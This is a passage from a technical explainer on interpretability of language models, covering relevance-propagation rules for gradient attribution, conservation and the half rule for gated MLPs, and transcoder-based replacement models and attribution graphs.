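| Normalisation denominator | $r_i\big/\sqrt{\epsilon+\overline{r^2}}$ | $r_i\big/\big[\sqrt{\epsilon+\overline{r^2}}\,\big]$ |
| Attention weights | $\sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s$ | $\sum_s [A_{ts}]\,v_s$ |
| Activation gate | $g=u\,\sigma(u)$ | $g=u\,[\sigma(u)]$ |
| Multiplicative gate | $h=g\odot p$ | $h=\tfrac12\,g\odot p+\tfrac12\,[g\odot p]$ |

The third rule extends to other activation functions. For any function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)=0$, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replaces $\varphi(u)$ with $u\,[\varphi(u)/u]$, using $\varphi'(0)$ as the ratio when $u=0$. The ratio is the sigmoid for SiLU and the cumulative normal distribution for GELU, which GPT-2 and Pythia use. Those two model families have no gated MLPs, so they don't need the fourth rule.

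In PyTorch-like code, the four rules are:

```python
def rmsnorm(r):
    scale = (r.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return gain * r / scale.detach()

def mix_values(A, v):
    return A.detach() @ v

def gated_mlp(r):
    u, p = W_gate(r), W_up(r)
    g = u * sigmoid(u).detach()
    prod = g * p
    h = 0.5 * prod + 0.5 * prod.detach()   # score this tensor
    return W_down(h)
```

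Once the model uses these functions, the scores take a few more lines:

```python
m = logit_difference(model(clean_prompt))
grad = autograd.grad(m, h)[0]
contribution = h * grad                  # zero baseline
patch_estimate = (h_counterfactual - h) * grad
```

The neuron's activation is `h`, not `prod`. The two hold the same numbers, but the gradient at `prod` has already passed through the halving, so using it would halve every neuron's score relative to the scores of attention heads. Fast attention routines often don't return the weights `A`, but detaching the queries and keys before calling the routine has the same effect as detaching `A`, since the weights depend on nothing else. Either way, the queries and keys receive no gradient. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule in terms of detaching queries and keys.

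The normalisation step just before the logits also needs the rule. Without it, the products of the final residual stream's activations and their gradients sum to almost exactly zero, for a reason given below.

Implementations differ slightly in which parts of LayerNorm they freeze. Pythia's LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before dividing. Yao and colleagues freeze both the mean and the denominator, while Ali, Schnake and colleagues freeze only the denominator in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), because subtracting the mean is already linear.

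### Relevance propagation and conservation

The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain the outputs of image classifiers. LRP starts from the output value and works backward. At each layer, it divides the relevance of every neuron among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. For a linear layer with inputs $a_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, the rule is

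$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

If $y=2a+3b$ with $a=1$ and $b=2$, then $y$ is 8, and an output relevance of 8 splits into 2 for $a$ and 6 for $b$. The relevance in each layer should add up to the output being explained, a property called conservation. Many versions of LRP add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, which absorbs a little of the total relevance.

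In this example, multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same scores, $1\times2$ and $2\times3$. Ali and colleagues show that input times gradient can be rewritten as a relevance rule for any layer, and that for a linear layer it is exactly the rule above. This suggested that one could design an LRP method simply by finding the layers where input times gradient fails to conserve relevance, making them linear by freezing a factor, and using ordinary backpropagation for everything else.

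Ali and colleagues found two such places in a transformer. In attention, the sum of the scores changes whenever the attention scores are correlated with the vectors being averaged, which is to be expected, since the model computes both from the same vectors. In LayerNorm, the sum at the input equals the sum at the output multiplied by

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}[r]}{\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}[r]} .$$

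The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If it is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through, because the derivative drops the component along the vector being normalised, as in the earlier normalisation example. With the attention weights and the normalisation denominator frozen, attention and normalisation both conserve relevance.

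The rule for activation functions appears in *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer that also uses SiLU and multiplicative gates. The paper shows that input times gradient at a SiLU equals the output plus a surplus of $\sigma'(u)\,u^2$. At $u=2$, the output is 1.76, but input times gradient is 2.18. Freezing the sigmoid removes the surplus. In a trained Mamba model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the sum of the input scores was far from the model's output with plain input times gradient, but close to it with their rules. They attribute the remaining gap to bias terms.

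A bias contributes to the output without belonging to any input, so its share is missing from the sum of the token scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing an implementation by setting all biases to zero, after which the token scores should add up exactly to the logit. Llama 3 has no biases in its linear layers, so the test works there without changes. The test catches most of the mistakes listed above. For example, a forgotten final normalisation gives a total near zero.

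For attributions to add up to the logit, the total must cover everything through which information passes. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues state this property for a layer's residual stream, summed over all dimensions and token positions. The attributions of one MLP's neurons need not add up to the logit, because much of the information bypasses that MLP. Attributions summed over neurons from different layers need not equal the logit either, because the neurons' total effects overlap.

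Whether the copy is linear also depends on the metric. A logit, or the difference between two logits, is linear in the normalised residual stream, but the log-probability of a single answer is not, because it involves the output softmax, which the table has no rule for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the log-probability of a single answer, so its scores can't be read as shares of the metric. The difference between two log-probabilities is linear, because the softmax's denominator cancels and leaves the logit difference.

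Not every LRP method freezes attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also propagates relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. It doesn't conserve relevance exactly, because a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, an effect Arras and colleagues compare to a bias. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes the same division among methods for vision transformers, where some propagate relevance through the values only and AttnLRP also propagates it through the product of queries and keys.

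### Why a gated MLP doubles the score

After the first three rules, every step is linear except the product in a gated MLP. With the sigmoids frozen at a vector $\mathbf s$, the neuron activations for an input $\mathbf x$ are

$$\mathbf h(\mathbf x)=\mathbf s\odot(W_{\text{gate}}\,\mathbf x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathbf x).$$

Doubling $\mathbf x$ doubles both factors and so quadruples $\mathbf h$. In general, $\mathbf h(\alpha\mathbf x)=\alpha^2\,\mathbf h(\mathbf x)$, which makes $\mathbf h$ homogeneous of degree 2. Arora and colleagues use Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions to work out how this affects the scores.

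The theorem takes two lines to prove. Suppose $f(\alpha\mathbf x)=\alpha^k f(\mathbf x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha\mathbf x)=k\,\alpha^{k-1}f(\mathbf x),$$

and setting $\alpha=1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf x)=k\,f(\mathbf x).$$

The left side is the total of input times gradient. For a function of degree 1, such as a linear layer without biases, this total equals the output, so the scores are conserved. For a function of degree 2, the total is twice the output.

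To apply this to the metric, use the chain rule. The total score at the MLP's input, counting only the route through the MLP, is

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial x_i}
=\sum_j\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial h_j}\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}
=2\sum_j h_j\,\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial h_j}.$$

The last sum is the total score of the neurons, so the input receives twice the relevance that the neurons had. The product rule also shows this. It gives the gradient one term for each factor, and each term multiplied by the input gives the full output. The method therefore counts the output twice, once for the gate and once for the other factor.

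The half rule halves the gradient through the product, which turns the 2 in the last expression into a 1. In the table, the rule does this by freezing half of the product, so the forward value stays at $h$ while the gradient halves.

Euler's theorem also explains why relevance goes missing in normalisation. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, lengthening a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so normalisation is homogeneous of degree 0 and its scores add up to zero.

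The half rule affects the ranking of components because the factor of two it removes applies once for every gated MLP on a route, whereas a uniform factor would not change the ranking. Without the rule, a route through three gated MLPs would count eight times as much as a direct one, and components in early layers would tend to rank higher just because they are further from the output.

### Other ways to divide a product

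Like the half rule, freezing one factor completely and giving the other all of the relevance restores conservation. LRP methods for recurrent networks, where a gate with a value between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal, did this first. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) gives the gate no relevance, on the grounds that it has already had its influence in the forward pass by determining how much of the signal gets through. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) credits the half rule's equal split to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018.

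The older rule has a stronger theoretical basis than the equal split. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), only the older rule follows from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives relevance rules from Taylor expansions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues still chose the equal split for Mamba because, they argued, it stays closer to the direction of the gradient. It also did better than freezing one factor when they tried both.

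The choice matters most when different components supply the two factors. Take a neuron $h=\operatorname{SiLU}(2a)\cdot3b$, where $a$ and $b$ come from different heads and both equal 1. The output is 5.28. The half rule gives 2.64 to each head. Freezing the gate gives 5.28 to $b$ and nothing to $a$, although setting either head's output to zero would make the neuron's output zero. In a transformer's MLP, both factors are linear functions of the same residual stream. A circuit should include a head that switches neurons on through the gate, so the half rule seems the better choice here.

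Patching either head alone has an effect of −5.28, which neither rule reproduces. The half rule divides a joint effect into shares, as conductance did for the product of two components in the previous section. Without the half rule, each head would score 5.28, which is the right magnitude for either patch alone, but the two scores would add up to twice the output.

### One gated unit, worked through

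A single unit with one input shows what conservation does and doesn't provide. Let

$$h(x)=\operatorname{SiLU}(2x)\cdot 3x,$$

and let the clean input be $x=1$. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, so SiLU gives 1.762 and $h=5.28$.

With the sigmoid frozen at 0.881, the unit becomes $0.881\cdot2x\cdot3x=5.28x^2$. Its slope at 1 is 10.57, so input times gradient is also 10.57, twice the output, as Euler's theorem implies. The half rule halves this to 5.28, the value of $h$. The original unit has slope 11.83 at 1, because its gradient also includes the change in the sigmoid.

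Suppose the counterfactual prompt lowers $x$ to 0.5. SiLU(1) is 0.731, so $h$ falls to 1.10, a change of −4.19. The gradient methods multiply their slopes by the change in $x$, −0.5. The original gradient predicts −5.91, which is too large in magnitude by 1.73, and the half rule predicts −2.64, which is too small by 1.55. The table also includes a smaller and a larger patch.

| Method | Slope at $x=1$ | $x\to0.9$ | $x\to0.5$ | $x\to0$ |
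|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change in $h$ | | −1.11 | −4.19 | −5.28 |
| Original gradient | 11.83 | −1.18 | −5.91 | −11.83 |
| Sigmoid frozen, no half rule | 10.57 | −1.06 | −5.28 | −10.57 |
| Sigmoid frozen, half rule | 5.28 | −0.53 | −2.64 | −5.28 |

Conservation does not ensure accuracy for a paired change. For the patch to 0.5, the version without the half rule gives the best of the three estimates, even though it violates conservation. The half rule is exact only in the last column.

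On a graph of $h$, the original gradient is the slope of the tangent at $x=1$, while the half rule gives the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at $x=1$. That line meets the curve at both ends, so it gives the exact change when the patch takes the input to zero. The curve is steeper than the line at $x=1$, so the half rule underestimates small changes, by slightly more than half as the size of the change approaches zero.

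In circuit work, a single head usually changes a later MLP's input only slightly, so the change falls near the first column of the table. If the later neurons behave like this unit, the half rule removes about half of the head's effect through each gated MLP on the route but doesn't alter its direct effect on the logits. Whether this harms the ranking depends on how much of each component's effect is indirect, and a researcher can find out only by patching.

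The size of the estimate also depends on which run the constants come from. *RelP* takes the gradient on the clean prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes it on the counterfactual prompt, to estimate the effect of inserting clean activations there. For the unit above, the counterfactual version freezes the sigmoid at its value for $x=0.5$. The half rule then gives a slope of 2.19 and predicts that restoring $x$ to 1 will raise $h$ by 1.10, but the true increase is 4.19. Both versions are called RelP, so comparing two sets of scores requires checking which prompt each gradient was taken on.

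### Zero baseline or activation difference

Step 4 of the procedure left open whether to multiply the gradient by the activation or by its change. With signs chosen so that a positive score means support for the behaviour, the two forms are

$$\text{zero-baseline:}\quad n(x)\cdot\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial n}
\qquad\qquad
\text{activation-difference:}\quad \big(n(x)-n(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial n}.$$

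The zero-baseline form estimates how much a component contributes to the metric on one prompt. The activation-difference form estimates the negative of the activation patching effect.

Only the zero-baseline form is conserved. In the gated unit, the zero-baseline score is 5.28 at both the neuron and its input. The activation-difference score is 4.19 at the neuron but 2.64 at its input, because the neuron's activation on the counterfactual prompt comes from the original network, where the sigmoid does change. The conservation argument therefore supports the half rule only in the zero-baseline form, and only experiments can justify using the rule in the activation-difference form.

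Conserved scores are convenient when there is no counterfactual prompt. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose zero-baseline scores were at least 0.5% of their metric, the sum of the five largest logits. A percentage threshold makes sense here because the scores are in the same units as the metric and don't grow with the number of MLPs on a route. The zero-baseline form also needs one fewer forward pass, and the prompts don't have to match token by token.

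The weakness of the zero-baseline form is that it gives credit to components that would be equally active on any prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues used this form to divide the activations of later-layer neurons among the input tokens, and most of the score went to the special token that begins every text. They suspect that this reflects attention sinks, which are positions that heads attend to heavily regardless of the text, and they leave the token out of their analysis. The activation-difference form would automatically give this token a score of zero. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token's activations are the same on both prompts.

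Zero is also a more natural baseline for some components than for others. A neuron with an activation of zero writes nothing to the residual stream, and many neurons are near zero on most prompts. An attention head, however, always outputs a weighted average of values, which need not be near zero.

The choice made little difference when Yao and colleagues scored the neurons of Pythia-1B both ways on subject-verb agreement. The two forms gave the same ranking for the top 50 neurons and shared 944 of the top 1,024. Yao and colleagues use the zero-baseline form because it is simpler to compute.

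The training data probably explain much of this agreement. The set has 400 pairs, balanced between singular and plural subjects, and the metric is always the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Suppose a neuron pushes toward "is" by 0.5 per unit of activation, whatever the subject. Its gradient is +0.5 on singular prompts and −0.5 on plural ones. If its activation is always 3, its zero-baseline scores are +1.5 and −1.5, which average to zero, and its activation-difference score is also zero. If its activation is 3 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, its zero-baseline scores are +1.5 and −0.5, which average to 0.5, while its activation-difference score is 1 on both kinds of prompt. Averaging over a balanced set removes the constant part of the activation and leaves half of the activation-difference score, so the ranking is the same.

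With only one prompt, nothing cancels, so the neuron with the constant activation of 3 would score 1.5 on a singular prompt and look like part of the circuit, although it carries no information about the subject. The close match in Pythia is therefore a poor guide to results on one prompt, or on a dataset where the correct answer is always the same. The activation-difference form is safer when a counterfactual prompt is available and the goal is to find what distinguishes the two prompts. For free-running text without a natural counterfactual, a researcher can use the zero-baseline form and then check whether the top components keep the same activations on unrelated prompts.

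## Replacing MLP layers with trained transcoders

Explanations from a linearised model are still in terms of the original neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Another approach replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, which are wide layers trained to give nearly the same output as an MLP for the same input while using only a few of their units at a time. These units are called features, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing, such as Polish surnames. Gradients through transcoders are used to score features instead of neurons. The scores are often easier to interpret, but they contain a new kind of error because transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly.

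### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder for an MLP with input $\mathbf x$ and output $\mathbf y$ as

$$\mathbf z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf y}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which is added to the output in proportion to the activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive activation. A transcoder usually has many more features than the MLP has neurons. The Qwen-3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna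 and Ameisen, 2026) have 163,840 features per layer, while an MLP in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 has 9,728 neurons.

During training, the language model stays unchanged and processes a large amount of text, and the transcoder learns to minimise

$$\|\mathbf y-\hat{\mathbf y}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

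A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture as a transcoder but reconstructs its own input. To connect an autoencoder feature before an MLP to one after it, a researcher has to take a gradient through all the neurons in between, and the result holds only for one prompt. A transcoder avoids this because its features carry information across the MLP. The direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers at the same token position is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. Apart from scaling by normalisation, this number is the same on every prompt, and only the first feature's activation varies.

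Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Transformers often strengthen the same piece of information over many layers. Transcoders trained separately for each layer then learn a similar feature in every one of them, which leads to long chains of near-copies. To shorten these chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

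$$\mathbf z^{\ell}=\operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf z^{k}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. All layers train together, with the loss

$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}-\mathbf y^{\ell}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf d_i^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\big),$$

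where $\mathbf d_i^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one, and $c$ is a constant. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. Including the length of the decoder vectors keeps the transcoder from avoiding the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoders.

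For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in the first layer. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from the input tokens to the output has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is easier to read but may leave out real steps. Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the per-layer graph, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original network also works this way, the simpler graph misrepresents how the network reaches the answer.

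### Full and local replacement models

Researchers build two replacement models from the same transcoders. In the full replacement model, the features at every layer take their input from that model's own residual stream, and their reconstruction replaces the MLP output. Attention works as usual, with weights computed from the altered residual stream. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so they can build up and make the final output quite different from the original model's.

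The local replacement model is specific to one prompt $p$. It requires a run of the original model on $p$, which supplies the attention weights and normalisation denominators. These stay fixed. The run also supplies an error term for every layer and token position,

$$\mathbf e^{\ell}=\mathbf y^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell},$$

which the local model adds to the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant.

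With these additions, the local model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on $p$. Both models start from the same token embeddings. Fixed attention weights then give the same attention output in the first layer, so the transcoder receives the same input as the original MLP. The reconstruction plus the error term equals the original MLP output, so the next layer also starts from the same residual stream.

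With the error terms included, the logits match the original model's exactly, however bad the transcoder is. If a transcoder always returned zero, the error terms would contain the entire MLP output. As with a linearised model, matching outputs are therefore no evidence that the replacement is good.

Even a small error term is weak evidence that a transcoder will respond to interventions as the MLP does. Suppose an MLP squares its input, $y=x^2$, and a transcoder imitates it with a single feature $z=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ and a decoder weight of 2. At $x=2$, both return 4, so the error is zero, but the MLP's slope is 4 and the transcoder's is 2. If an intervention lowers $x$ to 1, the MLP returns 1 but the transcoder returns 2. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, but a first-order Taylor approximation has the correct slope at its starting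 point, and the local model's construction does not ensure this.

How closely the replacement responds to perturbations as the original does is its mechanistic faithfulness, and measuring it takes interventions on both models.

### From features to edges

Researchers can use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph for the prompt. The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

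To derive the weight of an edge, take a target feature $t$ with encoder vector $\mathbf w_t$. Before JumpReLU, its value is $h_t=\mathbf w_t\cdot\mathbf x_t$, where $\mathbf x_t$ is the MLP input at its layer and position. With attention weights and denominators fixed, $\mathbf x_t$ is a linear function of everything that earlier nodes wrote to the residual stream. A backward pass from $h_t$ starts with the gradient $\mathbf w_t$ at the MLP input. Let $J^{\blacktriangledown}_{s\to t}$ be the matrix that carries this gradient back to the place where a source feature $s$ writes its output. If $s$ has activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $\mathbf d_s$, the edge weight is

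$$E_{s\to t}=z_s\;\mathbf d_s^{\top}\,J^{\blacktriangledown}_{s\to t}\,\mathbf w_t .$$

$J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The triangle marks stop-gradients on attention weights, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs. The stop-gradient on MLP outputs blocks every route through another MLP, so the effect is direct. An effect through another feature appears in the graph as a path with two or more edges. Effects through changes in attention weights don't appear.

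A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so its edge adds up what it writes before the target reads:

$$E_{s\to t}=z_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(\mathbf d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top}J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell\to t}\,\mathbf w_t .$$

For an embedding or an error term, the vector itself replaces $z_s\,\mathbf d_s$. Because everything is linear, the edges into a feature add up to $h_t$, apart from any biases.

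Suppose the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", and the residual stream has only two dimensions. At "keys", a feature for plural nouns has activation 3 and decoder vector (2, 1). At "cabinet", a later feature for plural verbs has encoder vector (1, 2). A single head attends from "cabinet" to "keys" with a weight of 0.5, and its value and output matrices together swap the two coordinates. For simplicity, the normalisation denominators are 1.

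The backward pass starts with (1, 2). Going back through the head swaps and halves the coordinates, giving (1, 0.5). Its dot product with the decoder vector is $2\times1+1\times0.5=2.5$, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge weight of 7.5.

Now suppose the verb feature has two other inputs, −2.5 from the embedding of "cabinet" and +1 from an error term. With the 7.5 from the plural-noun feature, they add up to 6. If this is above the verb feature's threshold, its activation is also 6. Turning off the plural-noun feature would lower the sum to −1.5 and switch the verb feature off. Its activation would fall by 6 rather than 7.5, because it can't go below zero. Edge weights add up to a feature's value before the threshold is applied, so even inside the local replacement model, an edge weight can differ from the effect of removing its source.

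A single backward pass can compute all the edges into a feature. Hanna and Ameisen inject the feature's encoder vector as the gradient at the MLP input, then take the dot product of the resulting gradient with each earlier node's output. For a logit, they inject the token's unembedding vector (the weights that turn the final residual stream into that logit) minus the average unembedding vector. A whole graph takes one backward pass per target node, while RelP takes only one in total, but many of these passes can run in parallel. Graphs for the Qwen-3 models took from a few seconds at 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two at 14 billion.

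The open-source library *circuit-tracer* is designed for this procedure. According to its PyPI page, the default settings limit a graph to 7,500 feature nodes and select the most likely next tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

### Error nodes and pruning

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the original network, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed depends on the layer's input, but the local model treats it as a constant, so tracing a behaviour back to the prompt stops at the error node. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written with scrambled capital letters. Almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what caused the refusal.

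To measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and divide them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. With $N$ for the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I .$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. In the example above, the absolute weights add up to 11, so the verb feature gets 68% of its input from the plural-noun feature, 23% from the embedding of "cabinet" and 9% from the error term. Suppose the plural-noun feature gets 80% of its own input from the embedding of "keys" and 20% from another error term, and the verb feature is the only input to the logit. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes, which here is $0.23+0.68\times0.8$,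 or about 77%.

A second score, graph completeness, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and embeddings instead of error nodes, without requiring a full path back to a token. Higher is better, and the score is unrelated to a circuit's completeness as defined earlier. On a prompt from a patent text, the 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder had a graph completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same graph completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

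An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning first ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keeps the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. In *Circuit Tracing*, this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the behaviour explained falls by only 20%. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the library uses the same ones by default.

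The next table gives their results for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

"Behaviour explained" here means graph completeness, with the pruned nodes counted as errors. It is computed without running the model with those nodes removed, so it can't be used to measure faithfulness. As in GradDrop, taking absolute values also hides whether a node supports or opposes the answer.

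### How well replacement models match the original

The best-known figure for the full replacement model comes from Anthropic's 18-layer research model. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, of 10 million features, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the result only as agreement on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection. Ordinary text contains many easily predicted tokens, so agreement on such text would probably be higher.

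The same transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and used 88 features per token on average. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% and used 235 features per token.

Open models now have comparable tools. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that explain about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95. These scores are higher than the 18-layer model's on the patent prompt, but such scores depend heavily on the prompt. One of the paper's example graphs, with a replacement score of 0.77, is for the simple prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'.

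*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user, and reports much higher agreement. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the replacement model had the same top token 98.7% of the time. Comparing this with Anthropic's 50% is risky because the prompts all follow a few templates and end with the beginning of a structured answer, which narrows down the next token. Such figures also depend on whether the replacement model includes error terms and fixed attention, which together would bring agreement to 100%.

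Despite this close match, removing the top ten features from the small model's circuits for storing and retrieving facts changed the probability of the answer no more than removing random active features did. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model has no detectable circuit of this kind, at least in its MLPs. The result also shows that a replacement model can reproduce the output almost perfectly even when its highest-scoring features have no measurable effect.

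### Reconstructing a layer and replacing the model

Training minimises each layer's reconstruction error, but a replacement model is useful only if later layers respond correctly to the reconstruction. These goals can conflict. Suppose an MLP outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second coordinate. Reconstructing the output as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 1, about 1% of the output's squared length, but loses all the information those layers use. Reconstructing it as (7, 1) gives a squared error of 9 but has no effect on the rest of the model.

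*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, a February 2026 paper on comparing models with transcoders, adds a "bridging" loss to training, which helps the transcoders' outputs work with the layers that follow. Without this loss, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the KL divergence from the original model's output increased, most of all when transcoders replaced the last few layers. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but got unstable and noisy results.

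*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) is the most detailed comparison. It tested transcoders against the original MLP with most of its neurons set to zero. On each token, this sparsified MLP keeps only the neurons with the largest activations, usually between 32 and 128. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average output. They measured how closely the full replacement model matched the original by the KL divergence between their outputs.

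On Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, the sparsified MLP initially did badly on both measures, with more than 100% of the variance unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Other models showed the same pattern. They conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

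The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, the measure used to judge the result, while the published transcoders got no similar tuning. However, the map has only about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 features. The experiment shows that low reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well the whole replacement works, but it doesn't test whether transcoders with the same tuning would do as well as the neurons.

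### Features that resemble neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons. A neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors, one for each factor of the product. When the neuron's activation is large, it responds mainly to the sum or the difference of these vectors, depending on the activation's sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector is similar in direction to this sum or difference and its decoder vector is similar in direction to the neuron's output weights. The cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

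Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features are a minority but are active far more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they make up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers, but in the last third of the layers they make up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders.

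As the squaring example showed, a transcoder can match an MLP's output without matching its slope. Neuron features also account for most of the agreement in slope. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is about 0.3. Neuron features alone reach the same value, while the other features reach about 0.05. The similarity is low partly because a few dozen features can't reproduce a matrix that depends on thousands of neurons. But in late layers, an equal number of the MLP's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

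A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B supports this view. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the less closely aligned features that write to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

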